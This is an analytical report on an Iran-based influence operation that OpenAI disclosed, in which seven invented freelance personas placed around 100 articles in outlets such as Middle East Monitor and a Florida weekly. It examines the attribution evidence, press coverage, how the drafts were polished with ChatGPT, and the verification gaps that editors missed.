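# The news outlets that published Iran's invented journalists, and the reporting that followed

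## What was Operation Bogus Bylines, and who ran it?

Bogus Bylines is OpenAI's name for an Iran-based operation that placed almost 100 articles in real publications under the names of seven invented journalists. The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026 and generally covered international politics, the 2026 war involving Iran, Israel and the United States, and the consequences of American military action. OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, disclosed the operation on 8 October 2026. It had seen the work in progress because the operators used ChatGPT to revise their drafts and to write the emails offering them to editors.

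OpenAI treats the case as an influence operation. Its August 2026 report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, defines covert influence operations as "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" by actors who hide their identity or their intentions. Under this definition, even an entirely accurate article can be part of an influence operation if the people behind it pretend to be somebody else.

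A byline names an article's author. A pitch is an email in which a writer offers an article to an editor. A persona, here, is an invented author with a name, a biography and often social media profiles.

OpenAI disclosed Bogus Bylines in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which also covers an unrelated Russian operation that OpenAI calls Dark Clark. A false front is a person or organization that looks independent and hides whoever controls it. The Russian operation used a think tank in Latin America, with real employees who apparently did not know whom they worked for. Bogus Bylines, the Iranian operation, used seven invented freelance writers.

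### The seven names

The seven personas were Ericka Feusier, Sophia Gonzalez, Michael Harrison, Ervin B. Hoskins, Alice Johnson, Noah Lamington and Jenny Williams. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026), an essay for the website EA WorldView, lists all seven and says most were presented as Western freelance writers or commentators interested in international affairs, human rights and conflict. Most claimed to be American, while Lamington supposedly lived in New Zealand.

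These biographies are thin, which probably helped, because an editor checking on a freelance writer with a general interest in world affairs has no employer to call. The operators also did not need to steal a real journalist's name, which would have left a victim who might notice and complain.

Mina also points out that readers were deceived about who was making the arguments, though the arguments themselves could include legitimate criticism of American or Israeli policy.

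### Timeline

The dates up to the disclosure come from Mina and two other sources. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) is a report for the security news site The Record, and *Erfundene Journalisten* (Iran Journal, 2026) is a German-language account of OpenAI's findings.

- July 2025: the earliest article that OpenAI identified came out.
- March 2026: articles began to appear faster, after the war had broken out. In the same month Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, shut down an Iranian influence campaign in which the name Michael Harrison had turned up.
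- August 2026: Meta removed Hoskins's Instagram account. By that month OpenAI had banned all the ChatGPT accounts in the network.
- October 2026: the latest article that OpenAI identified came out.
- 8 October 2026: OpenAI published its report. The American public radio network covered it the same day in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), and so did Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, for the trade site CyberScoop.
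- 9 October 2026: the news agency AFP's story ran as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Bezhan and Langmoen, in *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media*, looked at one of the personas for RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster.
- 28 October 2026: Mina's essay appeared. By then the Washington Post had traced one Hoskins column to a weekly newspaper in Florida.
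- 26 November 2026: Miller (2026), in *Iran-Based Influence Network Used AI to Impersonate Western Journalists*, took up the operation's attempts to reach Australian opinion. Miller's outlet, Iran News Update, is a partisan site hostile to the Iranian government.

The operation began about eight months before the wartime rush, so it was not set up in response to the war. The operators already had bylines in print when the fighting started, and the war gave them a subject that editors wanted articles about.

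OpenAI had banned the accounts by August, yet the last article dates from October. OpenAI counted articles "published or syndicated", so the October article may have been one outlet's reprint of an older piece from another. An editor may also have held a submission for two months, or the operators may have continued without ChatGPT, using another company's model or none. OpenAI's ban could stop the operators from drafting with ChatGPT, but it couldn't stop them from using the same names or stop editors from publishing drafts they had already received.

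### The evidence for Iran

OpenAI placed the operation in Iran because the accounts appeared to originate there, their users wrote mostly in Persian, and they reached ChatGPT through VPNs, Antoniuk reports. A VPN routes a user's connection through another server, so websites receive that server's address instead of the user's.

None of this evidence is decisive on its own. Persian considerably narrows the range of possible operators, but millions of people speak it in Afghanistan and in the diaspora. Using a VPN shows that someone wanted to hide their location or get around a block, but not where they were. The wording "appeared to" in the reported finding suits evidence of this strength.

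Better support comes from X and Instagram, which had no part in OpenAI's investigation. Both attach location information to accounts, and the Hoskins persona had an account on each. According to The Straits Times, Instagram's information put the Hoskins account in Iran, while X's showed a connection through a "West Asia android app". The displayed biography said Hoskins was American. Mina describes the labels together as showing activity from Iran, which slightly overstates what X's label shows, since West Asia includes many countries. This evidence covers only one of the seven personas.

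Iran Journal reports that the Harrison name had already attracted notice in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign to sway public opinion. If the two Harrisons are the same invention, Meta found part of Bogus Bylines seven months before OpenAI published, and its evidence, which came from social media accounts rather than ChatGPT prompts, would corroborate OpenAI's. Michael Harrison is a very common name, so a match of names alone would prove little. The match counts for more here because both campaigns came from Iran and both used covert persuasion, but it does not show that the same people ran them, and Iran Journal does not claim that they did.

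### What OpenAI concluded about the operators

NPR quotes OpenAI as saying that the activity "appeared consistent with a commercial actor running a for-hire influence campaign". OpenAI added that it could not identify the actor. Johnson reports the same wording and says that OpenAI named no group, and Antoniuk notes that it identified no individuals or organisations. OpenAI did not name any ministry, intelligence service or branch of the armed forces.

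The attribution covers the operation's location and, with less confidence, the kind of organisation behind it, but does not include a name. "Consistent with" means that the behaviour is what one would expect from a firm selling propaganda, though other kinds of organisation could behave the same way.

OpenAI has used the formula before. Its *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) described a campaign aimed at Africa and Britain that "originated in Russia" and looked like the work of a marketing company. There too, the country and the type of actor were separate findings, and together they did not establish that the Russian state was responsible.

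The operators used ChatGPT to prepare figures for internal reports on their results, including those of the social media comments they posted as a sideline. According to Iran Journal, they counted the views of the posts they commented on, not the views of the comments themselves. An unread comment on a post with a million views would therefore be reported as having a million views. OpenAI called this misleading.

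Those reports were presumably meant to impress someone. A contractor would have good reason to write them to justify a fee, so they fit the commercial reading, but they also fit others. In the Russian case, according to NPR, the operators also had ChatGPT write up their work for unnamed superiors and took credit for things they had not caused. Subordinates exaggerate their results in government offices as much as in commercial agencies, so the reports are good evidence that the operators answered to someone, but they do little to identify who that was.

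### "Based in Iran" and "run by the Iranian state"

If the for-hire reading is right, the operation had a client, but OpenAI has not named one. A company in Tehran can work for a ministry, a political faction, a wealthy individual or a customer abroad. The client could still be the Iranian state, since states hire contractors, partly so that they can deny the work later. But the operation's link to Iran does not prove that the state was involved.

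The best argument for a state connection is the subject matter. The articles criticised American military action during a war between the United States and Iran. The operation's commenters also posted more than two dozen batches of hostile Persian replies under posts by Iran International, a Persian-language television channel based in Britain. Few private customers seem likely to pay for that combination, while Iran's government would probably welcome it. But this argument rests on motive, and it applies equally well to a loyalist businessman or to a firm working on its own account in the hope of winning a contract. Nobody has made public a payment record, a contract or instructions from an official, any of which would settle the matter.

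In September 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, published an investigation that covered several Iran-related operations. By Mina's account, these included state-aligned organisations that disguised where their political material came from, and security-linked operators who tried to unmask anonymous social media users. Mina finds no evidence that these cases and Bogus Bylines formed a single campaign. But they show that AI companies do report links to a state when they believe they have found them. OpenAI reported none for Bogus Bylines, which suggests that its evidence did not establish any, though the two companies may also have different standards for reporting them.

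Much of the press coverage was less precise than OpenAI's report. AFP's story in The Straits Times presents the report as an example of how "state actors" exploit AI tools, which goes beyond OpenAI's assessment of the Iranian case. NPR and RFE/RL both refer to "Iranian operatives", which is defensible if it means people who operate in Iran, but many readers will take it to mean agents of the Iranian government. Radio Farda, RFE/RL's Persian-language service, stays closest to the finding with its headline, *گزارش اوپن‌ای‌آی از شبکه‌ای با منشأ ایران*, which describes a network "of Iranian origin".

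In their reports, NPR, The Record, CyberScoop, AFP and Iran Journal included no response from the Iranian government and did not mention asking for one. OpenAI accused no Iranian institution, so reporters may have had no obvious office to contact.

### What outsiders can check

The articles, with their bylines, dates and author biographies, were at first all on public websites, and reporters looked them up within a day of the disclosure. When NPR reported on 8 October, one outlet had already taken down the author pages, while the posts on another were still up. The Hoskins accounts on X and Instagram appeared to be suspended by the time AFP wrote about them, so the location labels are now available mainly as screenshots that OpenAI supplied. Meta and X presumably still hold the underlying data and could confirm or correct the labels.

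Only OpenAI has the rest of the evidence, including the Persian prompts, the VPN connections, the internal reports and nearly everything that supports the commercial reading. It also has the only evidence linking the seven names. Outsiders can establish that Jenny Williams and Noah Lamington have no traceable existence, but only the ChatGPT accounts show that the same operators worked on both. The number of personas and the total of almost 100 articles depend on that link. If OpenAI had wrongly attached a byline to the network, or missed an eighth, readers of the published articles could not easily have told.

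There is no particular reason to doubt OpenAI on these points. The Instagram label fits its account of where the operators were, and so, more loosely, does Meta's encounter with the Harrison name. Neither helps establish whether the operators worked for hire, as OpenAI judged. According to Iran Journal, OpenAI passed information about the network to the authorities, so at least one other party could examine it.

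## Which outlets published the articles, and what did they say?

Nine outlets are known to have published the articles, and a tenth may have. Most are left-leaning opinion sites or foreign-policy sites that take work from freelancers, and at least one is a small-town newspaper. The Washington Post named three in a report that the Ukrainian site InternetUA republished in translation: the Port St. Joe Star in Florida, the liberal American site Daily Kos, and Middle East Monitor, a London-based site that presents itself as a supporter of the Palestinian cause. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran spread anti-Israel, US disinformation to global media through fake journalists* (2026) adds five more. The ninth is the Canadian site Geopolitical Monitor.

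| Outlet | Country | Kind of publication | Personas | Articles known | Still online? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East Monitor | Britain | News and opinion site | Hoskins, Harrison, Williams, Johnson | At least 21 | No, the site says it removed them |
| Daily Kos | United States | Community platform of a liberal site | Hoskins | More than one | No, the site says it removed them |
| Port St. Joe Star | United States | Local weekly newspaper | Hoskins | 1 | Unconfirmed |
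| International Policy Digest | United States | Foreign-policy site | Lamington | At least 1 | Located by the Jerusalem Post in October 2026 |
| News Register | Probably United States | Probably a local newspaper | Gonzalez | At least 1 | Located by the Jerusalem Post in October 2026 |
| Common Dreams | United States | Progressive news and opinion site | Feusier | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Eurasia Review | Unconfirmed | News and analysis site | Feusier | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
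| IA Forum | United States | International affairs site | Feusier | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Geopolitical Monitor | Canada | Foreign-policy site | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| ZNetwork (possible) | United States | Left-wing news and opinion site | Gonzalez | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Middle East Monitor published 21 of the articles, about a fifth of everything OpenAI found, under at least four of the seven names. The nine known outlets published at least 30 of the almost 100 articles, counting one article wherever the number is unconfirmed. The real figure is higher, because the Jerusalem Post describes Feusier as having published extensively, but it is still not publicly known where a large part of the operation's output appeared.

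The Daily Kos articles appeared on its community platform, where users publish without an editor's approval, so they are weaker evidence of the operators' skill than an article that an editor accepted.

Two entries are uncertain. The Jerusalem Post does not say which News Register it means, and more than one American newspaper uses that name. The ZNetwork entry is based on an author page, ZNetwork's *Sophia Gonzalez*, which was online by January 2026 and describes an American activist and political analyst who writes "to challenge interventionism and promote diplomacy". This fits the persona well, and the News Register piece was also about diplomacy. But Sophia Gonzalez is a common name, and no news report has connected ZNetwork with the operation.

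### Why the counts differ

AFP, in The Straits Times, quotes OpenAI as saying "roughly a dozen online outlets around the world". Radio Farda says 12, probably because that is the natural way to translate "a dozen" into Persian. Mina says "more than a dozen". All three appear to report the same finding, and the differences mean very little.

The figure of 20 is harder to explain. The Washington Post reports "at least 20" news outlets and also attributes the number to OpenAI. *Iran Didn't Need to Buy an American Newspaper* (Brodsky, 2026), an essay on the newsletter platform Substack, gives the same figure but is probably not independent support for it. The essay dates from 9 October, and by that afternoon Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of other outlets' stories, was already repeating the Post's number, so Brodsky could easily have taken it from the Post.

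Reprints are the most likely reason for the gap. OpenAI described its dozen as fairly small outlets that mostly cover world politics and the Middle East. The Port St. Joe Star, a local paper, does not fit that description. It received its Hoskins column from PeaceVoice, which distributes opinion columns to many newspapers for possible publication. If other local papers got columns the same way, a count that included them could pass 20 without contradicting OpenAI's figure. OpenAI may also have given the Post a newer figure. A complete list of outlets and web addresses would show which explanation is correct.

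The total of almost 100 articles is similarly ambiguous because it includes syndicated articles, which several publications run in the same form. A column that appeared in five newspapers could count as one article or five. If OpenAI counted each appearance, the operators wrote fewer than 100 separate pieces, perhaps far fewer. The press reports do not specify how OpenAI counted.

It is also unclear whether most of the known outlets were the first to publish the articles they ran. The Star's column came through a distributor, which could have supplied it to many other customers. Feusier's work appeared on three sites, and the Jerusalem Post does not say whether they ran different articles or shared some. The route is simple only on Daily Kos, where users post their own work, though even those posts could have repeated something from elsewhere.

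Some of the coverage also makes the operation sound more American than it was. Newsroom America, summarizing the Post story, wrote that the articles went into "real U.S. publications", and Bezhan and Langmoen put "US Media" in their headline. Most of the known outlets are American, but the one with the most known articles is in London, and OpenAI used the phrase "around the world".

### What the articles were about

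The articles were mainly about the war with Iran. According to the Washington Post, they covered a range of Middle Eastern topics but often criticised the war's effect on Americans. In a typical example, the Hoskins column in Florida warned that Americans would still be paying for the war after the fighting ended. Feusier covered insecurity in Iraq and unemployment in the United States. Gonzalez's piece in the News Register was titled "When diplomacy becomes another weapon of war".

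These subjects suited the outlets. American readers of Common Dreams or Daily Kos can object to a war that costs money and jobs without sympathizing with Iran. Editors of left-leaning sites probably receive many such submissions from real people, so another from an unknown freelancer would not look strange.

The operation's social media comments were much cruder than its articles. i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026) describes comments that cast America as the aggressor, warned that Israel was an unreliable ally, and presented Iran as a victim standing up to pressure. The known articles contain little in support of Iran. Praise for Iran would have made an editor more suspicious than the articles' main subjects, harm to Americans and trouble inside Israel, which a Western freelancer could plausibly write about.

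It is difficult to judge how far the war changed the subjects the articles covered, because the press accounts describe the wartime articles much more fully than the earlier ones. The increase in volume is well established. The United States launched the war on 28 February 2026, according to *The Cost of the Iran War for the United States* (2026), an article in the military affairs publication Small Wars Journal, and the operation's output rose in March.

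AFP, Mina and the Jerusalem Post all mention that the earliest article dates from July 2025, but none of them gives its title, byline or outlet. The date may be a clue to its subject. Israel and Iran had fought a twelve-day war in June 2025, during which American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites, so American military action against Iran was already in the news when the operators began. If Gonzalez's biography on ZNetwork belongs to the operation, she was also presenting herself as an opponent of intervention before the 2026 war, which would mean the war gave the operators a bigger subject without changing their position. But a biography is weak evidence of what her articles said.

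### A close look at the Lamington article

International Policy Digest published *The Knesset Revolt Netanyahu Couldn’t Prevent* under the name Noah Lamington, the persona who supposedly lived in New Zealand. The article, which was online by 21 June 2026, is about an attempt to dissolve the Knesset, Israel's parliament.

The article argues that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had long asked Israelis to put up with political instability in return for security. War used to protect him by pushing other disputes aside, but this time, according to the article, it sharpened an old quarrel over the exemption of ultra-Orthodox men from military service. Reservists and their families were carrying a heavy burden and had less patience for an arrangement that spared others. Netanyahu's coalition depended on that arrangement, so the war was now weakening his government. The article concludes more broadly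 that a government cannot rely on emergencies forever, and that American support cannot make up for lost legitimacy at home.

Many Israeli commentators have made the same case about the exemptions. The tone is measured, and the writer even credits Netanyahu with extraordinary political instincts. The article never mentions Iran, which is odd for a long piece about wartime politics, especially one that came out of Iran. It refers throughout to "the war" without saying against whom.

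The text is thinly sourced, crediting Reuters three times and Al Jazeera once without giving the title or date of any report. It quotes nobody, and Netanyahu is the only politician it names. It supports most of its claims about public feeling only with phrases such as "many Israelis" and "critics argue". A writer could have put it together from a few news reports without knowing anyone in Israel, though the same is true of much honest commentary.

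Later events suggest that the crisis was real and the prediction of electoral trouble was reasonable. L'Orient Today's *As elections approach Netanyahu offers his partners legislative gifts* (2026) reports that the Knesset dissolved overnight from 16 to 17 July, ahead of elections on 27 October. Netanyahu was struggling in the polls by then, and a Channel 12 survey had put his party, Likud, behind Gadi Eisenkot's for the first time.

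The article's interpretation is less well supported. L'Orient Today also describes members of parliament rushing through a series of bills before the dissolution, mostly generous to the ultra-Orthodox parties and the far right. A coalition that can do this is still making bargains and passing laws, whereas the article describes the machinery of government as struggling to function. Israeli law required an election by 27 October 2026 in any case, so the parliament came very close to serving its full term.

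The article's only figure is a 110–0 vote for dissolution, which the writer treats as a sign that the coalition was falling apart. The Knesset has 120 seats, so many members of Netanyahu's own coalition must have voted in favor. Governments that expect to lose office sometimes support dissolution to control the timing. The figure is therefore poor evidence for the headline's "revolt", and the writer does not consider the other explanation. The later dissolution does not confirm the count, which an editor could have checked against the parliamentary record in a few minutes.

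This opinion piece gives a one-sided reading of a real event. Its weaknesses are common in opinion writing, and none of the evidence here shows that it contains a false statement about Israeli politics.

### What was fake

Many headlines suggested something worse. Bezhan and Langmoen's headline used "fake stories", and Radio Farda's used a Persian phrase meaning "fake material". The Jerusalem Post used "disinformation" in one version of its headline and "hoaxes" in another. *OpenAI Disrupts Iranian Operation Using AI to Impersonate Journalists, Spread Disinformation* (Stauffer, 2026), a post on the conservative American blog Legal Insurrection, also used "disinformation".

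The Lamington article described a parliamentary crisis that took place, so it was not a fake story, a hoax or disinformation in the usual sense, since all three involve false information. The Jerusalem Post has a subheading about false information, but it does not identify a false statement in the Lamington, Gonzalez or Feusier articles when it describes them. It objects that the Lamington piece "sought to portray political insecurity in Israel", although that insecurity existed.

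Stauffer's subheading has a better description, quoting a phrase about using the personas "to launder geopolitical, conflict-related messaging into their target audiences". Laundering hides where something came from, and a genuine argument can be laundered just as genuine money can.

The theme of American costs also appeared in the April 2026 Small Wars Journal article, which had no connection with the operation. The article argued that the war had imposed costs on the United States "far beyond the battlefield", and pointed to a depleted arsenal, an overstretched budget and fractured alliances. Hoskins's warning to readers in Florida was a milder version of this argument. The argument is open to dispute, but it was respectable in American military circles, and an Iranian operator's use of it does not make it false.

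Mina's view that the deception concerned the author, and not necessarily the claims, is therefore closer to the evidence than the headlines were. But it can also understate the problem with a false byline, because readers of an opinion column use the author's identity to decide how far to trust it. A warning about the war's cost carries more weight from an American who will help pay for it than from someone working in the country America is fighting. Lamington's supposed home in New Zealand also invited trust, since it suggested an observer with no stake in the outcome. When an article relies on "many Israelis" and "critics argue", readers have little to go on except the judgment of its author, who in this case did not exist.

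The statements that reporters have shown to be false are all about the authors. In its biography, Common Dreams' author page *Ericka Feusier*, from May 2026, calls Feusier an American freelance writer and ends with the standard line "Views expressed are her own". None of that is true. OpenAI's verification tool identified the portrait that ran with Hoskins's column in Florida as AI-generated.

In some of the coverage, "fake" may also have meant only that a machine had produced the text, which does not show whether the contents are accurate. Newsroom America, for instance, refers to "AI-generated fake articles".

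One article is not enough to judge the accuracy of almost 100. Feusier's pieces on American unemployment, for example, presumably contained figures that a reader could compare with official statistics, and some of those figures may be wrong. The lack of reported falsehoods is only mildly reassuring, because the reporters were mainly investigating bylines and had little reason to check every sentence. Checking has since become harder because Middle East Monitor and Daily Kos have removed their articles, at least 23 in total.

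## How were the submissions prepared, and what did editors see?

The operators tailored their articles to particular outlets before sending them. According to Mina's summary of OpenAI's findings, they routinely used ChatGPT for much of the copy editing, while a person made the decisions.

| Step | What the operator did | What ChatGPT did |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Supplied an article in English | No known part |
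| Assessment | Chose an outlet and asked how well the draft met its submission guidelines | Compared the draft with the guidelines |
| Revision | Decided whether to approve the changes | Suggested the changes |
| Pitch | Asked for a covering email to the editor | Wrote the email |
| Submission | Offered the article to the outlet under a persona's name | No known part |

It is unclear where the drafts came from. Iran Journal writes that ChatGPT checked and revised the articles. Antoniuk writes that the operators used it to improve them, and the Singaporean broadcaster CNA reports in *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* (2026) that they used it to edit them. All three accounts imply that a text already existed. But the operators mostly typed their requests in Persian, so either someone on the team wrote good English or the English came from a translation program or another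 chatbot. OpenAI could see what the operators pasted into ChatGPT, but not necessarily where it came from. "AI-edited" is therefore a safer description of the articles than "AI-generated".

CNA also reports that the operators used ChatGPT on all of the nearly 100 articles. That may overstate the number, because at least one article was published after OpenAI had closed the last of the accounts.

The comparison with the guidelines was probably the most useful step. An outlet's guidelines usually cover length, subject matter and whether it accepts previously published work. Editors publish them to reduce unsuitable submissions, so a pitch that follows them has an advantage over the many that don't. But guidelines usually require little information about the sender, so the operators could meet them in full without giving any evidence of who they were.

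The Jerusalem Post reports that OpenAI believes AI gives such operators "editorial ability" as well as fluent English. One example is checking a draft against the guidelines. Without that help, a writer in Iran with no experience of American opinion pages would have had to learn from repeated rejections what each editor wanted.

None of these requests would look suspicious coming from an honest freelancer. Many real writers ask a chatbot whether a column is too long or have it write a polite note to an editor. The false name made the submission deceptive, and a chatbot can't tell from a draft whether the named author exists.

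### What arrived in the inbox

The editor received an article in fluent English, on a subject in the news and adapted to the outlet's rules, with an email introducing the writer. Mina, Antoniuk and Iran Journal describe these emails only in outline, so it is unclear how much the senders claimed about the persona or whether they mentioned earlier articles. Miller refers more broadly to "correspondence to editors", which could include replies to an editor's questions, though the other accounts mention only the introductory email.

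Darren Linvill, who co-directs a media forensics centre at Clemson University in South Carolina, told NPR that AI had helped the operators produce text that "looked and felt and read authentic", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Editors could not count on awkward English here, though it used to be one of the easier ways to spot a foreign writer posing as an American.

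Signs of AI in the writing would not have helped editors much either. Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* (2026), written by an editor at a science publication, describes an influx of AI-written pitches. Some of these pitches presumably come from real writers saving time. An editor who suspected that a chatbot had polished a Hoskins column would still not have learned where he lived.

### What a search for the name returned

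An editor with a few minutes to spare could have looked the contributor up. The results varied by persona and by date, but they could include:

- **Earlier articles.** In mid-June 2026 Hoskins's author page at Middle East Monitor listed "Trump's Hormuz illusion: Why American oil will not protect US households", from 29 April, and "When peace becomes a media battlefield", from 17 June. He also had posts on Daily Kos. Johnson had an article at Middle East Monitor from March 2026 and, about a month later, one at Geopolitical Monitor.
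- **A biography.** Outlets ran short biographies of several of the personas. ChatGPT wrote Harrison's professional biography at the operators' request.
- **Social media profiles.** Harrison was on Medium, X and Facebook. Hoskins was on X, Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Johnson had an X account with more than 100 posts, according to Miller.

This is a respectable set of results for a minor freelance writer. Many real contributors to small opinion sites have less.

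Middle East Monitor's author page *Ervin Hoskins* (2026) shows how little a biography needed to contain. Its single sentence describes "an American freelance writer, peace advocate and anti-war activist" interested in justice, equality and international affairs. It gives no employer, university, home town or book. The activist label was useful because it explained in advance why his articles were one-sided. The page displayed the site's logo instead of a portrait.

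Hoskins's June article, which an influence operation had placed, was about the manipulation of news coverage. It began by warning that after the diplomats have met, a war continues in "headlines, guest segments and the emotional frame" through which audiences follow the peace. As in the Lamington article on the Knesset, the writer relied on Reuters for the facts, which required only an internet connection.

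An editor who searched for either name was unlikely to discover that the journalist was invented. Ervin Hoskins is a rare name, so the search would have returned mostly the operators' own work, all of it consistent. Michael Harrison is so common that the results would have included many real people, and the editor might have mistaken one of them for the author or given up.

The profiles were also weaker evidence than their number suggests. Anyone can open an account on these platforms for free, and people usually set up a Threads profile from an existing Instagram account, so Hoskins's presence on both was little stronger evidence than his presence on one. Contributors normally write their own biographies, so several pages that agreed with one another could all have repeated what the same few people in Iran wrote.

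### How one article helped to place the next

A published article made the next pitch more credible. It gave the operators a link to a real publication with the persona's byline, and the next editor might reasonably have assumed that the first had checked who the contributor was.

That assumption is only as reliable as the first editor's checks. A byline is strong evidence that the writer is real if the outlet would have turned away an invented person, but if the outlet looked only at the article, the byline just shows that somebody can produce a publishable column. The second editor could not tell from a search page whether the first outlet had checked the writer's identity. Each later editor who relied on the earlier bylines added another byline without adding a new check.

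The operators could start without an editor, because Medium and the community platform at Daily Kos let anyone publish. An article on either site would appear in a search alongside work that editors had chosen, and a busy reader could miss the difference. It isn't known whether the operators deliberately used these sites first, because the accounts of the case don't include the dates of the Daily Kos posts or of Harrison's work on Medium.

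Johnson's two articles fit the pattern. When the operators approached Geopolitical Monitor, they could point to a piece that Middle East Monitor had published a few weeks earlier. With Hoskins, they returned to the same outlet. Middle East Monitor created his author page on 29 April 2026, the date of the Hormuz article, so that was probably his first piece for the site. Its editors had already published him when they received the June article.

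It is hard to measure how much the growing list of bylines helped. The operation placed more articles from March onward, perhaps because each success made the next one easier, but the war had also just given editors a reason to want such articles. The number of rejections would help separate the two explanations. If editors turned down most of the early pitches and few of the later ones, the bylines probably made a difference. OpenAI may be able to estimate how many pitches the operators drafted, but the editors who declined them have had little reason to come forward, and some may never have known that the journalists were invented.

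### The warning signs

The clearest warning was on Hoskins's own social media accounts. The operators presented him as American, but Instagram's location information put his account in Iran and X's label put it in West Asia. An American freelancer living in Iran during a war between the two countries would hardly have left that out of a pitch about the war, so an editor who noticed either location had good reason to ask him about it.

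X and Instagram don't show an account's location next to its biography. On X, a reader has to tap the date the account joined, and on Instagram the location is under a menu item called "About this account". An editor who only checked whether Hoskins had a profile would have been reassured without seeing the locations that contradicted his biography.

Mina does not say when the location information became visible, and the exact date remains unknown. It is possible to narrow it down:

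- X began showing account locations in November 2025, about five months before Hoskins's first known article at Middle East Monitor. Instagram had shown them for some accounts since 2018. Both features therefore existed when he was pitching in the spring of 2026.
- Instagram's label on the Hoskins account must have been visible by August 2026 at the latest, because nobody could have looked it up after Meta removed the account.

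It is unclear when the operators opened the accounts and whether the labels showed the same locations from the beginning. Platforms can update a label when a user moves or connects differently. The information was public for some time before the removal, but some editors who accepted a Hoskins article may not have been able to see it.

The other signs were weaker. OpenAI found nothing from the network before July 2025, so these supposedly established commentators had short careers. An editor might have wondered what Hoskins had written before 2026, but many new writers start on opinion sites.

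Meta came across the Harrison name in March 2026, but Iran Journal does not say whether Meta published it at the time. If it did, that was a serious warning, but an editor would still have had to connect a report about social media accounts with a freelancer's email.

The biographies would have looked more suspicious side by side. The operators introduced both Hoskins and Feusier as American freelance writers with broad interests and no employer. But an editor at Common Dreams had no particular reason to read the author pages at Middle East Monitor. Middle East Monitor is the only outlet known to have had as many as four of the personas on its site, where somebody could have compared them.

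### Meta's removal of the Instagram account

Meta removed Hoskins's Instagram account in August 2026, about two months before OpenAI published its findings. Mina does not say why Meta removed the account and does not mention any warning from Meta to the outlets that had published Hoskins's articles. OpenAI had also banned all of the network's ChatGPT accounts by August. The two companies may have exchanged information, or the timing may be a coincidence.

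The removal probably did little to alert editors. Visitors to a removed Instagram account see a notice that the page is unavailable, much like the one they see if the owner has closed or renamed the account. The removal also left Hoskins's existing articles online and hid Instagram's location label. An editor who looked him up in September would have had to find the warning on X, where the label named only a region.

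## How did a column reach a weekly newspaper in Florida?

The Port St. Joe Star got its Hoskins column from PeaceVoice, an organisation in Oregon that had been sending it opinion pieces for years, so the paper's publisher probably never saw a pitch from the operators. The Washington Post traced the column's route with the help of the publisher and PeaceVoice's director. OpenAI could see the operators preparing their articles, but only the people who accepted an article could explain why.

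### The newspaper and the column

The Star is a weekly paper in Port St. Joe, a small town on the Gulf coast of northwest Florida. The Post calls it tiny, and the surrounding Gulf County has about 15,000 people. David Adlerstein, the publisher, picks opinion columns himself, which suggests he has few staff. He describes the area as very "red", meaning strongly Republican.

The column went online on 22 September 2026, and its web address gives the title as "The cost of American power in the Iran war". OpenAI's image tools generated the portrait that ran with it.

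The operators had already used the September column's theme, the war's lasting harm to Americans. Hoskins's April article for Middle East Monitor accused Trump of an "illusion" in its headline, but the September column was mild enough for a paper with mostly Republican readers.

The column appeared at least three weeks after OpenAI had banned the last of the network's ChatGPT accounts. Like the October article, it may have been with an editor for some time or been prepared without ChatGPT. According to the Post, OpenAI said Hoskins's work had been created with ChatGPT, but the Post does not report that OpenAI found a draft of this column. Only the column's portrait is specifically known to have been produced with OpenAI's technology.

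### Why the publisher accepted it

Adlerstein told the Post by email that he doesn't usually run PeaceVoice's columns, because of the area's politics. He made an exception for this one because he found it thought-provoking and it wasn't a harsh attack on Trump, which would have been a problem for many of his readers. He saw no need to check the column's origin or author, since he already had a relationship with PeaceVoice.

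Adlerstein judged PeaceVoice's columns on tone and interest. Most of them failed, but the operators' article did well on both. Perversely, he accepted a column by an invented peace campaigner after presumably turning down many real ones over the years.

The operators probably did not have the Star in mind, and they may never have heard of it, since PeaceVoice chose where to send the column. They may have written a moderate piece about what a war costs Americans because such a piece can suit newspapers of very different politics. Or they may just have been lucky that one publisher in a Republican county liked it.

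Adlerstein had some reason to rely on PeaceVoice. A distributor is useful to a small paper partly because it has already dealt with the author, and a publisher who called every outside columnist would lose much of that benefit. Neither the Post nor Mina reports any earlier trouble with PeaceVoice's columns. But Adlerstein's experience was with PeaceVoice, not Hoskins. Years of columns by real people are good evidence that a distributor is honest, but much weaker evidence that it would notice a dishonest contributor, because it may never have had to deal with one.

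Mina argues that newsrooms work hard to check facts and judge quality, but also rely on the assumption that contributors are who they claim to be. At the Star, Adlerstein judged the column's quality himself and left it to PeaceVoice to check the writer's identity.

If Adlerstein had searched for Hoskins online, he would have found Middle East Monitor's description of the writer as an "anti-war activist", along with the headline about Trump's illusion. He might well have rejected the column because he thought Hoskins was wrong for his readers, without suspecting that Hoskins was invented.

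Larger publications have made similar mistakes. The Post notes that in 2025 Business Insider and Wired removed articles they had published under the byline Margaux Blanchard, which a chatbot had probably written. Both have far more staff than the Star, so its size can't fully explain its mistake. It remained unclear who or what was behind the Blanchard stories, which suggests that the amount of detail OpenAI disclosed about Hoskins is unusual.

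Neither the Post nor Mina mentions a correction or an editor's note in the Star. If the column also ran in the printed paper, its print readers would need a printed note, because taking down the web page would not inform them.

### What PeaceVoice had checked

The Post describes PeaceVoice as a small liberal think tank. Hoskins called himself a freelance "peace advocate", which made him an obvious match for an organisation with that name.

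Neither account explains how the column got to PeaceVoice. The operators presumably offered it by email, as they did with other articles. A distributor was an attractive target because one acceptance could put the column in front of many editors, who would receive it from PeaceVoice, an American organisation they might already know, instead of from an unknown freelancer.

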